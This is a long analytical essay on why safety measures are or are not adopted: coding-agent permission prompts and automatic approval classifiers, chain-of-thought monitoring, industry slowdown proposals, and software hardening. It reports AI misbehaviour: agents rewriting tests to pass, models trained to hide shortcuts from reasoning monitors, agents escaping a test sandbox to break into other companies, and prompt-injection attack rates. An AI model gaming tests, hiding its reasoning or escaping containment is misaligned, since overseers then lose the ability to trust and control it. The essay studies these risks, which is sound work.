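Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. The 97% figure alone doesn't prove this. If 98 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 98% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, approves around 99% of the actions it examines, a rate that fatigue can't explain.

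The other figures are better evidence because they record deliberate choices, but they also need careful interpretation. A user who clicks "don't ask again" may be exempting one harmless command. Some of the sessions with prompts off probably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the company doesn't say how many.

The 39% comes from a different kind of question, in which Claude Code asks the user to approve a written plan before work starts. People evidently read these plans, and the figure suggests that programmers will pay attention when an agent asks about the result they want. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design, though, so the figure doesn't mean that they would notice a dangerous command 39% of the time.

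There is less evidence from outside the AI companies. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. These people checked the finished code carefully but paid less attention to what the agent did along the way.

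### An automatic check

In late March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as safer than skipping permissions for people who want to start a large task and walk away.

For the programmer with the failing test, it works as follows:

1. The agent reads and edits files inside the project without any check, because the programmer can undo those edits later.
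2. When the agent wants to run a command, use the web or change something outside the project, the classifier examines the action first. It works in two stages, like Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, and considers both how much damage the action could do and whether the user agreed to it.
3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
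4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the programmer.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was a big improvement for anyone who had been skipping all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

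False positives do less harm here than with control-flow integrity or Fable's filters. A false alarm from auto mode usually makes the agent try again, and the user may never notice.

### From option to default

Auto mode began as an option for customers on Anthropic's Team plan. Within about six months it was the default for nearly everyone who used Claude Code:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
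| Late March | Team customers can try auto mode |
| 7 August | Anthropic stops charging individual and Team customers for the check |
| 14 August | new sessions on individual and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 19 September | Anthropic stops charging Enterprise customers and those who pay by use |
| 28 September | terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan |
| Late October | Anthropic extends the default to most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

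The classifier reads and writes some extra text for each action it checks, and customers had paid a small charge for that text, as they did for any other use of the model. Anthropic dropped the charge and took on the computing cost itself, which removed a reason for customers to switch the check off.

Large organisations and customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft kept the old default for about six weeks longer. Anthropic said this would give their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* records the switch for all of them at the end of September. Administrators can still choose another mode for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

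On 4 November, Anthropic also made the automatic check the default in a setup guide for agents it hosts for customers. It told Enterprise administrators to expect an email before the other Claude apps changed in their organisations. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the normal starting mode. It calls the old one "Manual" and recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

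Anthropic's change did not affect anyone whose administrator had fixed a setting. People who had chosen another mode themselves might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. The new default therefore mainly affected people who had never chosen a mode. Some of them had probably been approving everything, and others may have been reading every prompt.

### The tester study

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding project with an agent. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

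The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had let through. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding an ordinary human reviewer to the automatic check would have made almost no difference in this experiment.

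The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence for approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about five out of six. Many may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that the agent was right to run it.

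The testers worked on an artificial project and had no files, customers or colleagues of their own to protect, which limits what the study can show about ordinary work. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not what for, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The rate for working programmers could be well above 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the automatic check.

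Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier rate of 0.4% suggests that this isn't a serious problem, though it came from Anthropic's own staff and an earlier version.

As a rough example of these rates, suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and ten of them are dangerous. With prompts on, people like the testers would answer 10,000 questions and stop one or two of the ten. Auto mode would stop about nine, but it would also block about 40 harmless commands, and in most of those cases the agent would just try again. With prompts off, all ten dangerous commands would run.

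### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also compared sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

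This comparison avoids the artificial project but has other weaknesses. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more minor problems in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. The result agrees with the tester study, but it wouldn't be convincing alone.

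Among business customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Keen users of coding agents were probably the first to adopt auto mode, and they may have produced more without it. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean better software. But some increase is plausible, because an agent that doesn't wait for approval can keep working while its user is away. Nuro, a company that uses auto mode in its research and engineering, leaves agents running at night and reviews their pull requests in the morning.

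Gusto, another customer, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. The classifier has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. For engineers who would otherwise have turned prompts off, even a fairly weak classifier would have been safer than no check at all.

### Codex starts with a sandbox

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex, by contrast, runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and usually with permission to change files only in the current project. Codex prompts the user only when it needs to go beyond these limits.

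To build the Codex sandbox, OpenAI's engineers had to use the security features of each operating system. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows. This is a large job, but OpenAI does it once for everyone. Claude Code's optional sandbox left more of the work to each user, and many chose the option that took no work.

The sandbox removes most prompts but not all. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from use inside OpenAI:

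| Of 10,000 actions by Codex | Number |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no approval needed | 9,280 |
| Needed approval to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Approved by the automatic reviewer | 713 |
| Blocked, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Blocked, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

Without the automatic reviewer, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests, which were often for something mundane, such as a simple network call. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the interruptions frustrated users and often made long background sessions impossible. Although 93% of the actions needed no approval, the remaining prompts led some users to switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

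OpenAI released its automatic reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. It cut stops for human approval by a factor of about 200. By the end of April, it accounted for most of the use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by text processed. OpenAI still requires its own staff to keep the sandbox on, so they can avoid most prompts but can't switch off all protection.

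How much an automatic check helps also depends on how well the agent's model resists attacks on its own. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make coding agents do something harmful. With all checks off, the attacks worked 19% of the time against an OpenAI model in Codex and 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models. Automatic review reduced the rate to 5.8% for the OpenAI model and to zero for the Claude models. Both companies have changed their software since the test in July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review, Codex's automatic reviewer, within weeks.

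### A safer default or a loss of human review

Anthropic presents auto mode as an improvement in both safety and speed. This is clearly right for people who had switched prompts off, since they gain a check and the only drawback is that it occasionally blocks an action wrongly. It is also right for people with very broad rules, because auto mode ignores those rules and sends the commands to the classifier. The tester study suggests a large gain, too, for people who approved nearly everything without reading it.

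Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, sees the change as a quiet loosening of safety. A team that had installed Claude Code with its original settings might have relied on the prompts, and now the agent can run commands without them. Ganglani objects that this could happen without anyone on the team agreeing to it. Anthropic announced its plans in August, but many programmers don't read announcements about settings they have never touched. Ganglani advises teams to decide whether they want automatic approval and to put their firmest rules where the software enforces them.

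Human review might also have worked better with a different design. The sandbox in Codex can remove more than nine-tenths of permission prompts, and Claude Code users gave plans much more thought than single commands. A person who sees three prompts in 10,000 actions has more reason to read each one than a person who sees hundreds. Anthropic compared auto mode with the existing prompts, but not with fewer or clearer ones.

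But fewer prompts alone would probably not be enough. The testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they had time to get tired. They might have done better with an explanation of what each command would do, but for an unfamiliar command, another AI model would probably have to write it. The person would then still depend on an automatic judgement.

The loss is most serious for people who actually read the prompts. They had information about their own systems that a classifier may lack, such as which database a colleague is using. They can return to Manual mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The old default prompted other users too, but it couldn't make them review changes, and a large share found a way to avoid answering.

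## Readable reasoning and waiting before release

A programmer who turns off Claude Code's permission prompts gets work done faster and takes on much of the risk. Some other safety measures mostly benefit people who have no part in the decision. For example, a developer can avoid training a model's written reasoning, so that monitors can still use it to learn what the model is doing, or wait before deploying a new model. The developer bears most of the burden of these two measures, whereas customers bear part of the burden of Fable's filters.

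### How training can hide bad reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which researchers call a chain of thought. For example, a coding agent trying to fix a program that fails a test may write that the bug is hard to find and that it could rewrite the test to always pass. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this and raise an alarm. A monitor that saw only the finished change might mistake it for an ordinary edit. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and answers alone.

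Changing the test is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. An obvious response is to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut. But training strengthens whatever scores well, and there are two ways to avoid this penalty. Suppose passing the test earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and the penalty is 1 point:

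| What the model does | Average points for the test | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to fix the bug | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Changes the test and writes about it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes the test without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating score worse than honest work, as the developer intended. But silent cheating still scores best, so with enough training the model will probably learn to do that.

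OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports both effects. When the researchers added a monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the training score, a small amount of training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much training, the agents hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. The penalty is tempting because a developer who tries it briefly may get a good result, but there may be no obvious sign of when to stop.

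Google later did something similar by mistake. In a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), it penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed the unmentioned ones.

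The penalty would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. Google could tell otherwise because it could also detect shortcuts that the model didn't mention. This is one company's report of one run, but it agrees with OpenAI's earlier experiments, and the effect appeared while Google was training a model rather than in an experiment designed to produce it.

### The monitorability tax

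OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep a model's reasoning readable. In *CoT Monitoring*, the tax is the improvement lost by not training hard against bad reasoning. The model may keep writing about shortcuts and taking some of them, whereas penalizing that reasoning would have made it look better and perhaps behave better for a while.

The term also covers extra computing. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2025, measured how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing. They used three kinds of test:

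- In an intervention test, they change something in the model's instructions, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that this affected the answer.
- In a process test, they use problems with known methods of solution and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- In an outcome-property test, they check whether the monitor can detect something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming test.

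The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can therefore match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total. Suppose the larger model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 4 units of computing each, and the smaller one needs 6,000 tokens at 1 unit each. The totals are 4,000 and 6,000 units, a 50% overhead that would increase the imaginary fleet from 10,000 servers to 15,000.

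These numbers are invented, and the real overhead depends on the models and the task. But an overhead that large would be much harder to accept than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newer weapons filter adds. A developer could limit the overhead by using the smaller model only where undetected cheating would do the most harm, such as in agents that can change the company's own security systems.

Guan and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which scores results but not reasoning, had not made OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max materially harder to monitor. At that point, keeping reasoning readable required little more than not scoring it during training. This may not hold for later models, which train for longer.

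Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to explain why. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning, and in April 2026 it published most of its test data so others could measure their own models. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls readable reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

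Outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows such a policy. A model that has learned to hide its shortcuts may look better behaved than one that discusses them, so a buyer comparing the two could choose the wrong one. Google's accident also shows that a company can break its own rule unintentionally, and someone would have to inspect the training process to catch the violation.

### Employees and executives ask for a slowdown

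Delay is easier for outsiders to see, and it became a public issue in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, its CEO, said afterwards that the company might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

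A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

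The letter's signatories asked the government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would "need to pace the rate of AI advancement". Supporting this required very little of the companies at the time.

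Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, asked for more on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that were more capable than OpenAI's and behaved as badly might take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weak models available. He believed that with current models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

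Amodei's plan had three parts. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with countries such as China. Amodei noted that some cooperation between companies is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

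The leaders of the main rival companies supported him the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these messages committed a company to a particular delay.

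### Why each company might wait for the others

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each does better individually by not cooperating. The numbers below show how good each result is for one developer:

| | Rival waits | Rival doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 3 | 0 |
| Developer doesn't wait | 4 | 1 |

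The developer gains a point by not waiting, whatever the rival does. If both reason this way, each ends up with 1 point instead of 3. A promise to wait doesn't help much, because each would gain by breaking it.

This may exaggerate the problem, because accidents also hurt the company responsible. OpenAI's breach, for example, interrupted its own training. If such risks reduce the 4 to a 2, a developer does best to wait as long as its rival waits too. The companies then mainly need to trust each other, and independent evaluators who confirm that everyone is waiting might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, someone would also have to punish companies that don't wait.

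A developer may also recover part of the cost through easier hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of why his strategy works, but it suggests that a safety measure can help with hiring even when customers don't care about it.

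### The November proposal

Part 2, published on 30 November, outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. These limits would include a waiting period after a company develops a significantly more capable model. Part 2 suggests "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), and a government agency could later make the period much longer.

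During the wait, the company couldn't use the new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, though the proposal doesn't stop it from selling the model to customers. The aim is to prevent each model from immediately speeding up work on the next. Amodei separately proposed that the government be able to block releases, training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the shorter wait to investors' pressure to keep up with competitors. Amodei described the 14 days as a start that Anthropic may extend.

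Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During that time, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

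According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI had delayed training in September after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet without permission. So both companies have accepted some delay without a law requiring it, OpenAI after an incident and Anthropic, it says, in advance.

### What a rival gains during the wait

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, offers a way to estimate the competitive cost. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. A rival that stays on this trend for *t* months multiplies its task length by 2^(*t*/3.6):

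| Delay | Months | Rival's task length grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.46 | 1.09 |
| Six weeks | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 60 days | 1.97 | 1.46 |
| 90 days | 2.96 | 1.77 |

If both companies started with a model that could do 27-hour tasks, the highest figure METR gives for public models, the rival's model could do tasks of about 39 hours by day 60 and 48 hours by day 90.

This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't wait, that the trend continues, and that the company that waits makes no progress. The last assumption is too pessimistic, because the waiting company's researchers can keep working with their older models. The calculation also uses task length as a measure of competitive strength, but many customers don't need a model that can work for 48 hours and would care more about its price or how often it makes mistakes.

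Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gives estimates from a model of AI development:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improved model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every improved model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

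These are medians with a lot of uncertainty, and the first row is based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027. The later milestone is delayed more because the delays accumulate. Each new model starts helping with research late, so the next model arrives later too.

For the first milestone, Lifland's estimates are close to the simple calculation. On METR's trend, a two-month lag is a factor of 1.47. But he estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. On METR's trend, three days is a factor of 1.02, compared with 1.30 in the table.

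Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Lifland asks how much later dangerous systems will arrive, while a company also has to consider how long it goes without a better product to sell. A training delay can therefore be expensive for a developer and yet delay dangerous systems only a little. A rule that stops new models from speeding up research seems to delay them more for each day the company goes without a better product.

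Investors' reaction to Anthropic's announcement is hard to judge. The company had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the day itself, the shares were about 8% higher in early trading, at $98.85. One morning's trading can't show that investors approve of delays, but they evidently didn't treat this one as a disaster.

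### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the rules wouldn't work for the many small, specialised models that businesses now use.

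The argument is strong in the case of audits and risk assessments. Suppose they cost every company that has to do them $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but half the budget of a startup that spends $20 million. The startup would need an exemption or have to give up.

It is weaker for the waiting period, which applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A startup that adapts an existing model for hospitals wouldn't have to wait and might gain time to catch up. The wait is hardest on a company that is close to the frontier and moving fast. Exempting small models also has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and alter.

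Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that otherwise their call would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's 14-day wait, its training delay and its outside evaluators partly meet that challenge. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Anthropic wants the law to impose.

Other critics object to a leading AI company being the one to ask for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down. A limit on the whole industry might help the leader stay ahead. Karpf doubts that AI companies should regulate themselves at all. This is a good reason to let a public agency set the limit, but it doesn't show that waiting is a bad idea.

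### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Companies had already allowed for competition in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 update says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

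Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause from October 2024. If a competitor was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little danger if the competitor's already existed.

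Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. *TIME* reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These clauses openly reflect the pressure on each company, but they can weaken one another. If a careless developer releases a dangerous model, others may lower their requirements in response, even with the limits OpenAI has set. A company that promises to wait only when it is ahead must also judge whether it is ahead. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, each could reasonably believe that another is ahead, so none would have to wait.

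### The White House Accord

A rule that applies to every company removes this excuse. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". As of early December 2026, the US government had obtained promises rather than passing such a law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

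This makes all six companies pay for auditors and safety staff, so none falls behind the others by doing so. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to judge each company by its own rules. A developer outside the six can also avoid the expense.

### The bills before Congress

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that politicians were slow to respond to the executives' requests. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fears were becoming "a panic". Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which was law.

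Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in which other costs they would impose:

| Proposal | What it adds | Cost it would make common |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | no binding federal safety standards | mainly testing, and the risk of a block |
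| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | government approval before an advanced model's release | delay before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | inspection, damages and perhaps slower progress |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to making everyone wait before release. But requiring approval before release doesn't by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one, which Amodei's waiting period is meant to prevent. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could restrict that use.

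Unlike a required safety measure, its liability rule would make a developer pay for the damage if its agents broke into another company's systems without anyone intending it. The developer would then have a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers, and it could choose the cheapest way to do so. The rule works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

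Outside evaluators working inside companies could also help keep models' reasoning readable. Amodei wants them to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished models. They could then check whether a penalty was affecting a model's reasoning, as one did at Google. Companies that don't train the reasoning would have less reason to fear that a competitor was secretly training its own model's reasoning to look better.

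Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's trend continued for that long, task length would grow by a factor of 32. Rules based on today's models might be badly out of date by then, so the regulator would need the power to revise them.

American rules also don't bind developers in China. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume the research, but as slowly as possible without falling behind.

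## What the cases share and where AI differs

Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each frontier model, although no law requires it. Eleven makers of routers and similar devices shipped no stack canaries at all, although compilers had offered them for more than 15 years. The size of a safety cost clearly isn't enough to predict who will accept it. The eight cases also differ in who pays, who benefits and who decides:

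| Measure | Measured cost | Compatibility work | Who pays | Who is protected | Who sets the default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries, non-executable memory, address randomization | 0–4%; about 10% for position-independent programs on 32-bit x86 | usually a rebuild | whoever runs the program | the same people and their customers | distributions, Microsoft, device makers | standard on PCs and phones, often missing from routers |
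| Control-flow integrity, memory integrity | 1–5% on average for control-flow integrity | heavy for strict checks and old drivers | programmers, computer owners | users of the program or computer | Google, Microsoft, each program's developers | partly on in Android and Windows, rare on Linux |
| C++ bounds checks | 0.30% across Google's servers | over 1,000 bugs to fix | Google | Google and its users | Google | on in nearly all its services |
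| Spectre defences | up to 19% at first, later less | little | computer owners | owners and cloud customers | Linux developers and distributions | on by default, some later narrowed |
| Memory tagging | 2% on Apple's M5, 8–56% on the Pixel 8 | bugs in apps | phone makers and owners | phone owners | each phone maker | always on in the iPhone 17, off by default on Pixels |
| AI filters | 24% more computing, later about 1%, plus blocked work | repeated retraining | Anthropic and blocked users | mostly third parties | Anthropic | on for everyone, with exemptions on application |
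| Permission prompts | users' attention | none | users | users and their employers | the agent's developer | many users switched them off; an automatic check replaced them |
| Readable reasoning, waiting | lost training gains, weeks of delay | little | the developer | mostly third parties | each developer | voluntary and partial |

### Low overhead

Google's bounds checks are the best evidence that low overhead explains adoption, because nearly all of Google's services adopted them once the slowdown turned out to be tiny.

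Device makers are the strongest counterexample. Yu and colleagues found canaries in most of the files from one router maker, AVM. If AVM could accept the slowdown, its competitors probably could too. Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward* reports that the Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a non-profit, studied firmware from 22 manufacturers and found its security getting worse. The lab called turning the protections on "very easy to do", according to *IoT vendors ignore basic security best practices, CITL research finds* (Porup, 2019).

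Virtual reality headsets are a similar case. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025) counted about 150 system files without canaries on Meta's Quest 1 in 2019 and about 300 by 2023. During 2019, Meta sharply reduced the number of files without another protection, which locks a program's table of library addresses. The researchers suspect that headset makers skip some hardening to save speed, but canaries add so little overhead on most processors that neglect seems at least as likely.

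A high overhead doesn't always prevent adoption either. Red Hat turned on the Meltdown defences despite a large slowdown, because it had nothing faster to offer.

### False positives and porting

Control-flow integrity shows how much porting matters. Trail of Bits never got Clang's strict version working on osquery, so its speed was irrelevant. People who build mitigations have drawn the same lesson. OpenBSD's slides about 17 years of such work list ease of use with old and new code among the features of a mitigation, alongside low overhead.

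The filters on Claude Fable 5 are the clearest exception. Anthropic released them knowing they would block almost everything in biology. Most of Fable's customers never asked about biology, and a false positive stopped only one answer, whereas a false positive in control-flow integrity stops the whole program. Anthropic could also retrain the filters later without asking customers to change anything.

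Google's bounds checks also crashed working services, but Google was able to fix the bugs because the people who wanted the checks could change the code. A Linux distribution that wants control-flow integrity has to persuade thousands of other developers to port their code. The need for porting probably prevents adoption mainly when the people who want a mitigation can't do the porting themselves.

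### Paying and benefiting

A party that bears the burden of a measure and also benefits from it can weigh the two. Google bought extra servers to run bounds checks and got fewer crashes. Tony Hoare's customers in the 1960s waited longer for their programs to finish and got results they could trust.

People will still refuse a safety measure that protects them if it takes more effort than it is worth. Claude Code's permission prompts took programmers' own time and protected their own files, but most users switched off at least some of the prompts. They may have been right, because the prompts took a lot of attention and, judging by Anthropic's experiment, prevented little harm.

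Anthropic's weapons filter is an exception of the opposite kind, because most of the people it protects are not the company's customers. Anthropic may have adopted it because of its values, its reputation or fear of regulation. The public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

### A default set by someone who can absorb the cost

Claude Code's automatic check best supports this explanation. Anthropic took over the computing cost shortly before it made the check the default.

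The Pixel doesn't fit this pattern, because Google could easily afford memory tagging but has left it off for most owners since 2023. A company can pay a customer's computing bill, but if tagging slows down a phone, the company can't take on the slowdown for the owner. Apple reduced the overhead with a better chip, and Google would have needed one too.

Linux distributions are an exception too. Their maintainers, who did not pay for users' processor time, made position-independent programs the default. That worked because few users noticed the slowdown. When a Spectre default halved the speed of some programs, kernel developers soon withdrew it.

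### Side benefits

The drop in crashes at Google after it rolled out bounds checking is the best evidence that mitigations can have side benefits. Similarly, Claude Code's automatic check lets an agent work overnight, which many users probably value more than the protection.

Spectre defences have no such benefit, yet most are still on by default. Memory tagging does have one, because its crash reports help programmers find bugs, but Google advises phone makers to turn it off in the kernel, partly because it would find too many. Finding a bug is useful to a company that can fix it the same day, but not to someone whose phone keeps restarting.

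### Why buyers don't pay for memory safety

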